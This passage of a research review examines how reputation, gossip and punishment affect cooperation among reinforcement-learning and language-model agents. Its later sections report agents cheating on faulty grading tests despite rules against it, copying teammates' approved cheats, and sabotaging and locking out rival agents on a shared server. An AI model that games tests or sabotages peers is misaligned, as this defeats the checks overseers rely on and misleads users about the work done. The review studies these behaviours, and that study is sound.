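In *A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of reputation and cooperation in human groups*, McKee, Hughes and colleagues (2021) avoided the delay by adding reputation to the reward. Their game, Clean Up, is about a public good rather than a contest. Five players collect apples in an orchard, but the apples grow more slowly as a nearby river becomes polluted, and stop growing if it gets too dirty. Any player can clean the river, but not while picking apples.

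The researchers built in the norm that cleaning is good. An agent lost about 2.7 units of reward for each unit its recent cleaning fell below the group average, and 0.18 for each unit above it. The larger penalty represents the wish not to look worse than others, and the smaller one represents the wish not to be exploited.

McKee and colleagues trained 120 agents under each of two conditions. In the identifiable condition, agents could see how much each group member had cleaned recently. In the anonymous condition, noise obscured this. The researchers then had 120 people play in groups of five, with seven episodes under each condition. In the identifiable condition, people saw each player in a different colour and a bar showing how much each player had cleaned. In the anonymous condition, the other players all looked alike, and people saw only their own bar.

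Hughes, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Modeling human reputation-seeking behavior in a spatio-temporally complex public good provision game*, give the averages:

| | Agents, identifiable | Agents, anonymous | People, identifiable | People, anonymous |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group score | 604 | 339 | 1,227 | 982 |
| Steps spent cleaning | 422 | 299 | 396 | 337 |
| Turn-taking (0 to 1) | 0.75 | 0.56 | 0.62 | 0.58 |
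| Separate territories (0 to 1) | 0.42 | 0.58 | 0.36 | 0.42 |

Identifiability raised the score by 78 percent for agents and 25 percent for people. The scores themselves aren't comparable, because people played longer episodes in which apples grew faster.

Agents cleaned more when they were identifiable, as expected, since the added penalty depends on information that the anonymous condition obscured. How groups organised the work is a better test of the model, because the reward did not specify it. When they were identifiable, both agents and people took turns at the river more and divided it into territories less. Turn-taking accounted for 47 percent of the gain in score among agents and 29 percent among people.

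The 2025 paper reinterprets the same experiment and data, so it isn't independent confirmation. Hughes and colleagues argue that the added reward captures competitive altruism, in which people try to appear more generous than their peers. They point out that earlier ways of making agents cooperate in Clean Up, such as giving them a dislike of unequal rewards, don't depend on who did what and so shouldn't be affected by anonymity. They don't claim that their model is the only one that could fit the data.

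People's questionnaire answers fit the reputational explanation. Their concern about what others thought of their cleaning averaged 4.0 on a seven-point scale when they were identifiable and 1.8 when they were anonymous.

Hughes and colleagues also suggest that turn-taking emerged because apples soon become scarcer when a cleaner leaves the river, so other players can easily learn when to step in. Staying in five separate territories works too, but agents that move at random at the start of training are very unlikely to do it long enough to discover this.

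Although Clean Up is a public-goods game, people's payoffs in it had the same order as in the hawk-dove game. A lone free rider among four cleaners collected 466 apples on average, and players in groups where everyone cleaned collected 372. A lone cleaner collected 150, and players in groups where nobody cleaned collected 110. Players therefore did best by free riding if the others cleaned, but by cleaning if nobody else did.

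The model leaves out how agents come to agree that cleaning is good. It also doesn't require anyone to respond to a bad reputation. Players could fine one another, but the researchers did not vary this option.

### Learning to punish

*Investigating the Impact of Direct Punishment on the Emergence of Cooperation* (Dasgupta and Musolesi, 2023) studied learners that had to do the punishing themselves. Five agents played a repeated prisoner's dilemma for 2,000 episodes of ten rounds. Depending on the experiment, agents could punish their own partner after each round (direct punishment), an agent from another pair (third-party punishment), or both. In some experiments, they also used public reputation scores to choose their partners at the start of each episode.

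The researchers supplied the norm, which raised an agent's score by 1 for cooperating and lowered it by 1 for defecting. Punishing a defector added 2 points, and punishing a cooperator subtracted 3. An agent that defected and then punished another defector therefore gained 1 point overall, the same as an agent that cooperated and punished nobody.

Punishment took 3 from its target and 10 from the punisher, but the punisher got a reward if the target had defected. This reward was 7 in one version, for a net loss of 3, and 12 in the other, for a net gain of 2. With a net loss, agents never learned to punish, and cooperation failed in every experiment. The prospect of attracting better partners did not overcome second-order free riding. That benefit may have come too late, because agents chose partners only once every ten rounds and, with a discount factor of 0.9, valued a reward ten rounds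 away at only 35 percent of its full amount.

With a net gain, cooperation emerged in every experiment. The types of punishment differed in how well they worked:

- **Direct punishment** led to the highest total reward, especially with partner choice. Agents at first often punished cooperators, and cooperation took off only around episode 350. Later they punished almost only defectors and did so rarely, which left slightly more defection than third-party punishment did.
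- **Third-party punishment** led to more cooperation, and sooner, but agents never stopped punishing some cooperators. Dasgupta and Musolesi suggest that cooperation spread before agents had seen enough defectors to learn whom to punish.
- **Both together** produced the most cooperation in the fewest episodes but the lowest total reward, because agents had twice as many opportunities to punish.

The results show that learners will enforce a norm if enforcement is profitable. The researchers tested only two rewards, which is too few to determine how large the profit has to be.

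### Learning the norm from public sanctions

In *A learning agent that acquires social norms from public sanctions*, Vinitsky, Köster and colleagues (2021) had agents learn which acts to punish in two public-goods games. In the first, 16 agents plant and eat berries of three colours. Each colour grows faster the more common it is, so the group does best by planting a single colour, but half the agents prefer red and the other half green. The second is a version of Clean Up in which agents must agree on which of two kinds of pollution to remove. In both games, an agent's own colour shows what work it did last, or turns grey after it eats, so others can see what it did recently.

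Agents can zap one another. One zap freezes the target for 25 steps, and a second soon afterwards takes 10 points from the target and removes it for another 25. A public record lists every opportunity to zap, what the potential punisher saw and whether it zapped. Each agent uses the record to train a classifier, a program that predicts whether the group would punish a given act. The agent gets a small reward for zapping when its classifier predicts that the group would punish the target's act, and a penalty twice as large for zapping when it doesn't. The agents therefore learn the norm from the record, but their motive to enforce it comes from rewards and penalties that the designers added.

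These agents agreed more often than ordinary learners on what to plant or clean, and their groups earned more in both games. They punished other agents with about as many zaps as ordinary learners in the berry game and more in the cleaning game, so the improvement came from zapping different agents.

The agents could agree on a bad norm because they amplified whatever pattern of punishment arose by chance early in training. Some groups settled on blue berries, which no agent preferred, because they had started planting blue and punishing free riders before they learned anything better.

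In the cleaning game, Vinitsky and colleagues then tested agents that learned only from zaps they had seen themselves. Groups of these agents did better than groups of ordinary learners but worse than groups with a public record. Publishing sanctions as well as reputations could therefore help agents learn what others object to.

The classifier also had to stop learning partway through training. If it continued, earnings rose early and then quickly fell, possibly because once agents stop misbehaving, the classifier no longer receives examples of misbehaviour and loses its ability to recognise what to punish. Galan and Izquierdo found a similar weakness in Axelrod's metanorms.

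More rules can give agents more practice at enforcement. Köster, Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2020), in *Silly rules improve the capacity of agents to learn stable enforcement*, trained agents in a foraging game where some berries were poisonous but made agents ill only later. When eating these berries was taboo, other agents punished it immediately, which helped agents learn to avoid them. Prompt blame can therefore help agents learn to avoid other kinds of delayed harm.

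The researchers then added a taboo on a harmless berry. With it, agents learned faster and more reliably to punish violations and obey both taboos, and they did better in the middle stages of training. The researchers supplied the norm. Dasgupta and Musolesi point out that what was best for an individual was also best for the group, so the game was neither a contest nor a public-goods game. The experiment therefore doesn't show whether pointless rules would help agents that gain by breaking useful ones.

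### Learning both how to act and how to judge

*Bottom-Up Reputation Promotes Cooperation with Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Ren, Li and colleagues, 2025) introduces Learning with Reputation Reward (LR2), a method in which agents learn to judge as well as to act. The main experiments place 400 agents on a grid, where each plays with its four neighbours and then rates them. An agent's reputation is a running average of the ratings its neighbours give it, from 0 to 1.

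An agent's reputation scales its training reward. In a typical setting, agents receive 60 percent of their payoff whatever their reputation, and the other 40 percent in proportion to it. Suppose mutual cooperation gives a payoff of 1 and defecting against a cooperator gives 1.37. Cooperators had reputations of about 0.75 in this game, so mutual cooperation is worth 0.9 to them. Defectors had reputations below 0.1, so exploiting a cooperator is worth less than 0.88.

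Agents learn to rate neighbours in whatever way raises their own later payoffs. They also lose some reward when their ratings differ from those of other raters. A small penalty worked best, and too large a penalty could reduce cooperation. Rating itself doesn't reduce the rater's payoff, so these experiments don't test whether agents would keep rating if it did.

Ren and colleagues tested LR2 in prisoner's dilemmas, stag hunts and hawk-dove contests. The table shows the rate of cooperation in the prisoner's dilemmas and hawk-dove contests. The reward is 1 for mutual cooperation and 0 for mutual defection.

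| Game | Defecting against a cooperator pays | Cooperating with a defector pays | No reputation | Reputation only observed | LR2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 1.1 | −0.1 | 0% | 95% | 100% |
| Prisoner's dilemma | 1.3 | −0.3 | 0% | 0% | 98% |
| Hawk-dove | 1.1 | 0.1 | 50% | 99% | 100% |
| Hawk-dove | 1.3 | 0.3 | 49% | 98% | 99% |

In both hawk-dove games, theory predicts a stable mix of equal numbers of hawks and doves if agents meet at random, and learners without reputations came very close to that. The match is weaker evidence than it looks, because each episode also started with half the agents cooperating. Adding reputations removed nearly all aggression, even when agents could only observe them and their rewards did not depend on them. In the harder prisoner's dilemma, observing reputations had no effect on its own.

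Both hawk-dove games reward sharing more than the classic one does. Two agents that share get 2 in total, compared with 1.2 or 1.6 when one exploits the other. In the classic game with V = 4 and C = 10, on the same scale, a hawk that meets a dove gets 1.4 and the dove gets 0.6, which is also 2 in total. Peña and colleagues' theorem excludes this boundary case, where sharing and exploitation give the same total, and these two tests don't cover it either.

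Scaling rewards by reputation could backfire if fights bring losses, because a bad reputation would reduce the penalty for fighting. For example, a hawk that gets −3 from a fight would count it as only −1.8 if its reputation were 0. Ren and colleagues' hawk-dove games avoid this problem because their lowest payoff is 0.

They also compared learned judgement with fixed norms in prisoner's dilemmas where cooperating with a defector pays −0.33. The columns show rates of cooperation as the payoff for exploiting a cooperator increases:

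| Rule of judgement | 1.30 | 1.33 | 1.35 | 1.37 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learned (LR2) | 82% | 55% | 33% | 15% |
| Scoring | 80% | 53% | 28% | 11% |
| Simple Standing | 52% | 47% | 42% | 37% |
| Shunning | 3% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Stern Judging | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Ren and colleagues conclude that LR2 consistently does better than the fixed norms, but one of those norms, Simple Standing, led to more cooperation than LR2 in the two hardest games. When they raised the share of the payoff tied to reputation from 40 to 50 percent, LR2 reached at least 92 percent cooperation in all four games, though the fixed norms might benefit from the same change.

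LR2's results are so close to Scoring's that its agents may have learned roughly the same rule, which is to rate cooperators well and defectors badly. The agents in Anastassacos and colleagues' study usually settled on Scoring too. Scoring is probably easier to learn than Stern Judging because the judge doesn't need to know anything about the judged agent's partner.

Cooperation also depends on how many others each agent deals with. In the easiest of the four games, cooperation was 97 percent with three neighbours, 82 percent with four and 1 percent with eight. On the grid, cooperators survived partly by forming clusters, which is easier when each agent has few neighbours. When agents met random opponents instead, cooperation was at least 98 percent with one or four opponents per round but zero with eight. Cooperation may therefore be hard to sustain on servers with many clients.

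LR2 also depends on nearly all agents taking reputation into account. When 10 percent of agents pursued only their payoffs from the game, cooperation in the same game fell from 82 to 35 percent, and with 30 percent of such agents it disappeared. A competing agent's operator can easily leave reputation out of the agent's reward.

A newer method, COOPER, does not use the added reward. In *Learning to cooperate with emergent reputation via multi-agent reinforcement learning* (2026), agents learn how to judge and respond to reputations entirely from their payoffs in the game. When they trained with agents of the same kind, norms and cooperation emerged together on several types of social network. Under COOPER, a bad reputation can lower an agent's reward only through how others treat it. Again, delayed blame can deter an agent only if the agent is patient enough and others notice its aggression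 often enough.

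## How language-model agents respond to blame and reputation

As the reinforcement-learning agents in the previous section train, each reward or loss adjusts their weights, the numbers that determine how a model responds. A developer normally fixes a language model's weights before releasing it, so after release, blame can change an agent's behaviour only through the text it reads, such as a message from another agent, a record of past acts or its own notes.

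Seeing a teammate's behavior accepted can influence an agent strongly but briefly. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, gave agents programming problems with a faulty test that they could pass only by cheating. Some agents first saw that the system had accepted a teammate's cheat. On a second problem in the same conversation, with no teammate's work in view, 70 percent of them cheated, compared with 32 percent of agents that had seen no earlier work. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the corresponding rates were 39 and 32 percent. Restarting an agent may likewise erase what it learned from blame, even if other agents still have a record of what it did.

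A language model also starts with some knowledge of reputation, because its training data contains many accounts of gossip, cheating and revenge. It may therefore protect its reputation before it has lost anything through a bad one. The learners that Anastassacos and colleagues trained, by contrast, had to discover whether to help agents labelled "good".

Copies of one model also tend to act alike. In one Anthropic experiment, 18 of 30 agents gave their branch of a shared software project the same name. In another, agents that could talk during a repeated prisoner's dilemma settled on the same strategy and all defected at the same time. This similarity can help a reputation system, because copies that read the same record should usually reach the same verdict, which reduces the risk of a punishment dilemma. However, they will also tend to make the same mistakes.

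To test reputation, an experimenter has to compare agents that know about each other's conduct with otherwise identical agents that don't. *SODE* (2026), for instance, has a model play one round of a prisoner's dilemma against a stranger, and gives the model either no information or a summary of the stranger's recent acts. Other researchers have made such comparisons in whole groups of agents, mostly in games about helping. The best-documented conflicts between language-model agents included no such comparison, so they can suggest that reputation is needed but can't show whether it would work.

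### Gossip among self-interested agents

Zhu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Talk, Judge, Cooperate*, built a system called ALIGN in which agents judge each other in their own words. The main test is a donation game in which agents are told to maximise their own long-term payoff. No two agents meet twice, so a recipient can never repay a donor. Instead, the recipient broadcasts a comment on the donor to the whole group, in one of five tones from positive to negative. Later donors read these comments along with their own memories before deciding whether to help.

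In theory, gossip can sustain helping if the game has no known end and the discount factor is at least c/b, essentially the same threshold as for reinforcement learners. If agents know which round is last, they have no reason to help in it, so they have no reason to protect their reputation in the round before, and so on back to the first round. Even when both conditions hold, nobody ever helping is also an equilibrium, so the theory can't predict which outcome a group of language models will reach.

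The researchers tested eight models, each in groups made up only of that model, with and without gossip. The table shows how often donors helped when the game had no known end.

| Model | Without gossip | With gossip |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o Mini | 36% | 99% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 8% | 60% |
| LLaMA 4 Maverick | 0% | 94% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1, chat mode | 0% | 94% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1, reasoning mode | 0% | 100% |
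| o4-mini | 0% | 98% |
| Kimi-K2 | 0% | 73% |
| Qwen3-235B | 0% | 69% |

Averaged over the eight models, helping rose from about 5 to 86 percent. The three lowest results with gossip are imprecise because they varied a lot across each model's five runs.

Agents seem to have responded mainly to the effects they expected gossip to have. Each was a donor only about four times per run, which left little time for a refusal to have consequences for it. In their written reflections, cooperative agents mentioned reputation and long-term payoffs, while uncooperative ones stressed that helping meant an immediate loss and that the recipient couldn't repay them. Agents also generally helped more often as the researchers raised the discount factor.

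Models that reason at length before answering followed the incentives more closely than chat models. When the game had a known end, the reasoning models mostly refused to help even when agents could gossip, while some chat models kept helping. Reasoning models mostly criticised donors that refused, whereas chat models mostly made neutral comments.

Zhu and colleagues tested whether the wording mattered by replacing the comments with a 1 or a 0. Agents then helped far less unless they knew in advance which number meant good. Even when they knew, several models did worse than with full comments. Ordinary language gives agents a shared idea of what counts as bad conduct, which the labels in the reinforcement-learning experiments did not provide.

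Gossip also offered some protection against dishonest agents. When one agent always refused to help and never commented, the others helped it less as its refusals added up. In another test, two agents refused everyone, praised each other and slandered the rest. With most models, the other agents still earned more than the two colluders, because they could check the gossip against their own experience.

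ALIGN avoids two of the difficulties of the hawk-dove game. Agents give up nothing by commenting, so k is zero and they have no reason to leave the blaming to others. They also gain by acting on a bad reputation, because a donor that refuses to help an offender keeps what it would have given. Gossip might work less well when agents can punish an aggressor only by fighting it.

### Removing reputation but keeping gossip

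In ALIGN, agents learn about strangers only through gossip, so without gossip they have no reputations. Ren, Fu and colleagues (2025) separated reputation from gossip in *Reputation as a Solution to Cooperation Collapse in LLM-based MASs*. In their system, RepuNet, an agent writes a short assessment of each partner after a meeting, with a score from −1 to 1. It also assesses its own reputation and decides whether to gossip and whether to stay connected to the partner.

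Twenty agents running GPT-4o mini used the system in three settings: a prisoner's dilemma, a voluntary energy-saving programme and an investment game. The table shows the average rate of cooperation over the last five rounds.

| | Prisoner's dilemma | Energy saving | Investment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reputation and gossip | 93% | 85% | 98% |
| Reputation only | 90% | 81% | 96% |
| Gossip only | 46% | 29% | 26% |
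| Neither | 9% | 19% | 17% |

Agents needed to form lasting assessments from what they saw and heard. Without gossip, cooperation fell by only 2 to 4 percentage points, presumably because agents in a group of 20 could learn about many others first-hand, as Wu's agents did in the prisoner's dilemma.

Agents with RepuNet formed clusters of cooperators and cut off those with bad reputations. An agent gains by dropping a bad partner, just as a dove gains by avoiding a known hawk, so no agent has to make itself worse off to blame another. But these results don't show how much the threat of exclusion contributed to cooperation. RepuNet also makes agents consider what others think of them, which alone could make them more cooperative. Some agents also had instructions from the start to care about the group, which probably helped.

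About 90 percent of the gossip in the energy-saving setting was positive. Ren, Fu and colleagues describe this as a preference for good news, unlike the human habit of passing on bad news. The evidence for a preference is weak, because about 85 percent of agents were taking part by the end, so accurate gossip would also have been mostly positive. If agents do hold back bad news, their gossip would be a poor way to warn others about an aggressor.

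### Reputation over several generations

In an earlier study, *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents*, Vallinder and Hughes (2024) let strategies pass from one generation of agents to the next as written advice. Twelve agents started with 10 units each and played 12 rounds of a donation game in which recipients got twice what donors gave up. Donors saw what share of its resources the recipient had last given away, what the agent it gave to had donated in the round before, and so on for up to three steps. The half of the agents with the most resources survived, and new agents read the survivors' strategies before writing their own. This continued for ten generations.

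All the agents in a run used the same model. Groups using Claude 3.5 Sonnet generally became more generous, those using Gemini 1.5 Flash changed little, and those using GPT-4o became less generous. In each model's best run, the average share that donors gave away rose by 4.35 percent per generation with Claude and 1.23 percent with Gemini, and fell by 1.65 percent with GPT-4o.

A group's initial generosity also seemed to affect whether cooperation developed. In the two Claude runs where it failed to develop, first-generation donors gave away 44 and 47 percent of their resources on average. In the three successful runs, they gave 50, 53 and 54 percent. The researchers suspect a threshold below which mutual generosity can't develop, though five runs are too few to locate it.

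Vallinder and Hughes shortened the record from three steps to one but never removed it. When donors saw only the recipient's own last donation, generosity grew less in the Claude groups and no longer grew in the Gemini groups. The longer record lets a donor see that a recipient gave little to someone who was stingy, which is the kind of information observers need to apply Standing and Stern Judging. It also gives a donor a better idea of how generous the whole group is, so the greater growth in generosity does not necessarily come from more refined moral judgement.

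*LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (2026) points out that strategies might change between generations because a model tends to make them more or less generous whenever it rewrites them, rather than because of selection. New Claude agents were often more generous than the survivors whose advice they had read, and new GPT-4o agents were often less so. To measure this drift, an experimenter would have to repeat the process without selecting for success.

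### Why reputation did less in mixed groups

Results are less encouraging when different models play together. In *CoopEval*, Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared reputation with three other ways of supporting cooperation, using six models and four games. They told each model to maximise its own points. The table shows average payoffs on a scale where 0 is the payoff if all agents defect and 100 is the payoff if all cooperate.

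| Arrangement | Score |
|---|---|
| One meeting, no support | 7 |
| New partners, with a record of each partner's own past rounds | 32 |
| New partners, with records of the partner's past partners as well | 23 |
| Repeated meetings with the same partner | 59 |
| A mediator that can act for the players | 70 |
| Contracts with payments between the players | 80 |

Impatience doesn't explain the low scores for reputation. In the prisoner's dilemma, cooperating took 1 from an agent and gave its partner 2, and there was an 80 percent chance of another round after each one. If a defector's next partner always responded by defecting, the defector would save 1 now but lose an average of 1.6 later.

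That calculation works only if enough partners punish defection. If a defection counts against an agent for one round, at least five in eight must do so to make cooperation worthwhile. In a mixed group, an agent can't assume that others use the same rule. Uncertainty about other players' intentions appeared in 58 percent of the models' explanations of their choices under reputation, an unusually high rate. Agents in ALIGN faced copies of themselves, and the comments they read included a judgement as well as the facts.

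Many agents also began by acting selfishly. In the first round of two of the games, models other than the two Gemini versions chose the selfish option 50 to 100 percent of the time, so other agents had no reason to trust them based on their early records. Anastassacos and colleagues' learners had a similar problem early in training.

Extra information about a partner's past partners seems to have made results worse, whereas Vallinder and Hughes found that it helped. The two scores, 32 and 23, are too imprecise to be sure they really differ. The tasks also differ, because agents in the older study could improve their rules over ten generations. Reputation also worked slightly better in *CoopEval* when the game was less likely to continue. This contradicts both the theory and the ALIGN results, and Tewolde and colleagues leave it as an open question.

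They then simulated users switching to more successful models. Cooperation rose to between 90 and 100 percent with repeated meetings, mediators and contracts. They couldn't run this test for reputation, because an agent's results under reputation depend on a sequence of partners. The low scores for reputation therefore come from a fixed mix of models, and they might also rise if users could switch.

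### Paying to punish

Vallinder and Hughes also let donors punish a recipient by giving up some of their own resources to take away twice as much. Gemini agents punished in 14.3 percent of encounters, and their groups earned much less than without the option. GPT-4o agents punished in 1.7 percent, with little effect. Claude agents punished in only 0.06 percent, yet their groups earned somewhat more than without the option.

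A credible threat can work even if no one carries it out, as when blame has already removed the hawks. This may explain the gain in the Claude groups, but results varied so much between runs that the gain could also be due to chance. The Gemini result is easier to interpret, because an agent that punishes too readily destroys resources, just as harsh blame does when observers often accuse the wrong agent.

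*Corrupted by Reasoning* (2025) had agents play a public-goods game in which they chose each round between a group that allowed sanctions and one that didn't. In the first group, an agent could spend 1 token to take 3 from another member or to give another member 1. This creates the second-order free-rider problem again. The paper's title refers to reasoning models that became free riders in the game.

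Zhu and colleagues dispute the idea that reasoning makes models uncooperative. Their cleanest comparison is DeepSeek-V3.1, which they ran with and without reasoning. It never helped without gossip in either mode, and with gossip it helped slightly more often when it reasoned. In *CoopEval*, recent models defected in single meetings whether or not they reasoned first. These results suggest that a model's ability to reason matters less than whether its situation makes cooperation worthwhile.

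### Agents that attack one another

Unlike these games, the one in *Is Lying an Emergent Behaviour in LLMs?* (Bhandary, Carucci and colleagues, 2026) includes fighting. Agents build industrial and military capacity, and each can attack one neighbour per turn. For example, if an attacker with 5 military units meets a defender with 2, both lose 2, and the attacker can seize up to 3 units of the defender's industry. Industry also uses up a shared environment, and everybody loses if it runs out.

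When agents could see their neighbours' situation, they attacked more. This fits the theory of fighting reputations, because an attacker can then pick a victim it is sure to beat. Surprisingly, more of the shared environment survived, and agents were more likely to survive together. Aggression towards rivals can therefore rise while overuse of a common pool falls.

Reputation in the game concerns honesty. Agents announce their next attack, and their neighbours can learn how well each agent's past actions matched its announcements. An agent that always announces its attacks and then carries them out would have a perfect record. Announcements reduced the risk of extinction but did not stop the fighting. The shared environment also lasted longer when agents had reputation records and information about its condition. Bhandary and colleagues had falsely told the agents that green industry would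 restore the environment, so the results may not carry over to agents that understand their situation.

### Three agents and one server

Anthropic staged a conflict closer to real work. In each episode, three copies of the same model had four hours to rewrite a program on a shared server in another programming language. Each had instructions to use a different language, and none knew at first that the others existed. Only one version could end up in use, so the agents couldn't split the resource as two doves do in the hawk-dove game.

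All the models Anthropic tested soon assumed that the other agents were obstructing them on purpose, and they began to sabotage each other's work. Anthropic sorted the endings into four types, which correspond roughly to outcomes of the hawk-dove game:

| Ending | What happened | Nearest hawk-dove outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Force | One agent locked the others out | A hawk wins a fight |
| Passivity | All but one agent gave up | Doves yield to a hawk |
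| Truce | All the agents agreed on a resolution | Doves settle peacefully |
| Not settled | The conflict was still going on at the end | Hawks keep fighting |

Each model took part in 120 episodes. With Mythos 5, 98 percent ended in a truce. With the older Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, most ended by force or without a settlement, and dozens were still unresolved when time ran out. Most episodes with Opus 4.8 and the Mythos models ended within two hours.

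Some episodes ended in a truce but were not peaceful throughout, because a Mythos agent first locked the other two out and later restored their access so that all three could reach an agreement. More capable models can use force more quickly as well as negotiate better, so Anthropic treats the ability to settle conflicts as separate from general ability.

Apologies were common in the episodes that ended well. Agents left messages admitting what they had done, removed their harmful code, explained that their instructions conflicted and asked for a human to decide. One Opus 4.8 agent wrote that its peers had "behaved with integrity" and that it had "behaved badly". These responses resemble the contrite strategy of making amends by yielding. Removing the code matters more than apologizing, because it gives up an advantage that a bluffing agent would want to keep.

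The apologies may not have caused the truces. Agents that had already decided to stop fighting would have reason to apologise, and Anthropic did not run a version of the experiment in which agents could not apologise. An apology could still help by correcting an agent's false belief that its rivals want to harm it. Once the agent learns that they are following instructions, it has less reason to expect another attack.

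In several episodes, Mythos 5 agents agreed to hold a performance contest between the three languages, and the losers accepted the result. A visible difference in performance settled the dispute, much as arriving first does in the conventions Maynard Smith and Parker describe. However, one agent looked for measures that would seem neutral but favour its own language, and the losing agents gave up the tasks their users had set them.

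Reputation had almost no role in this experiment. The agents had no history with each other, no outside observers judged them, and an agent that won by force faced no consequences in later episodes. The differences between models show that some are more willing than others to make peace. A test of reputation would have to let agents meet new opponents after each conflict and compare a version that includes a record of earlier conduct with one that doesn't.

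Anthropic's remark that agents have "no reputation to lose" comes from its discussion of whom agents believe. In one experiment, an agent made 10 to 15 decisions based on reports from four others, one of which sometimes lied. The reports overlapped, so the agent could find the liar by comparing them. As the lies became more frequent, Mythos 5 still decided correctly about 85 percent of the time, while the Sonnet models' accuracy fell to 62 percent. Better models can evidently work out who is unreliable. But the liar followed a script and lost nothing when others stopped believing it, so the experiment doesn't show how agents behave when their own reputation is at stake.

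A single witness may also struggle to persuade a group. Anthropic had groups of four agents choose between two options, and distributed the facts so that those known to all four favoured the worse option. Groups of Mythos 5 agents reached a majority for the better option about 85 percent of the time, compared with only 17 to 36 percent for the other models. A single agent given all the facts almost always chose correctly. The only agent to see an act of aggression is in a similar position to a group member who knows something the others don't, since the others may keep their good opinion of the offender.

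### Objections without sanctions

Even a widely shared complaint has no effect if nobody can act on it. *A Case Study on Emergent Cheating and Whistleblowing in Autonomous Research Swarms*, a 2026 paper from Google DeepMind, describes an experiment in which 100 agents running Gemini 3.1 Pro worked on 71 mathematical problems. Clark (2026) reports in *Import AI 472* that the agents were forbidden to cheat and warned that cheats would get no credit. The agents had a public message board, private messages and a library that displayed every successful solution.

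In the first hour, the group solved 37 problems honestly. One agent then found a flaw in the grading system, and 27 minutes later agents had submitted accepted answers to the other 34. Clark gives four groups:

- **Exploiters** (9 percent) ignored the rule and cheated.
- **Converts** (5 percent) hesitated or refused at first, then cheated.
- **Whistleblowers** (24 percent) refused to cheat and objected.
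- **Unaware agents** (62 percent) never noticed the cheating.

The problems were a contested resource. The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway* explains that the first agent to submit an accepted answer claimed the problem for good, so cheats could take problems that honest agents were still working on. The agents that converted to cheating saw others cheat without losing credit and concluded that the warning was a bluff. In hawk-dove terms, b was zero, and all the agents could see this.

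Whistleblowers outnumbered cheats by 24 to 14. They warned their peers, filed reports and called for disqualifications, and some stopped work in protest. But nobody monitored the reports during the run, and the agents had no way to dispute a result, remove a false answer or penalise a cheat. Stopping work only hurt the agents that did it, because they lost any chance of solving further problems.

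The whistleblowers objected without being rewarded for it, whereas the reinforcement learners in Dasgupta and Musolesi's experiments never learned to punish when doing so reduced their net reward. But the whistleblowers gave up little to send most of their messages, and it is unclear how many would have given up something valuable to impose a penalty. The Next Web reports that the cheating recurred in independent runs. The DeepMind researchers recommend graduated sanctions and ways to resolve disputes, but they did not test a swarm that had them.

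### When a warning comes too late

Vaid's experiments offer one explanation for the whistleblowers' failure. The experiments involved six frontier models and 20,111 agents, counting agents again in each new round. Most used only gpt-5.6-luna. When its agents worked alone, 7 percent cheated. In teams, 94 percent cheated after seeing that the system had accepted a teammate's cheat, compared with 4 percent of those that saw only honest work.

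Warnings from honest agents worked well as long as the system had not approved the cheat. In one experiment, agents could see a teammate's cheat but no verdict on it, and 54 of 84 copied it. When an honest agent posted a warning in the team chat, 18 did. A second warning helped further in another experiment, where 61 of 80 agents cheated with no warning, 12 with one and 2 with two.

After the system had accepted the cheat, a peer's warning still reduced cheating, but 82 percent of agents cheated. When agents got the same warning but no verdict, 20 percent cheated. The system's approval thus outweighed a peer's objection. In DeepMind's swarm, the library displayed each cheat as a success before most agents had heard any complaint.

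Cheating could also spread without official approval. Vaid placed one persistent cheat in networks of 256 agents, where each agent saw the work of six neighbours. After three rounds, 30 percent of agents were cheating if the honest agents stayed silent and 12 percent if they posted warnings. None of the 3,055 agents cheated on a second problem, so the spread depends heavily on the task. It also depends on the model, as Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test all 84 times it saw an accepted cheat.

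These warnings named the faulty test and the rule against cheating. They told agents how to judge an act but did not give a cheating agent a bad standing that would affect its later dealings. The experiments therefore test whether agents accept a norm, which is one part of a reputation system.

Even official disapproval had a limited effect. An AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheating submissions, but 59 of the 172 agents that then saw one also cheated. They may have taken the rejected work as a useful method, since the test was faulty and failed every correct solution.

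One experiment came closer to blame with consequences. According to a line in the team's record, an audit had reversed the approval and the cheating agent had received a penalty. Copying fell from 96 to 68 percent. The reversal and the penalty appeared together, so either could have caused the drop, and the agents had no evidence that they would be penalized themselves.
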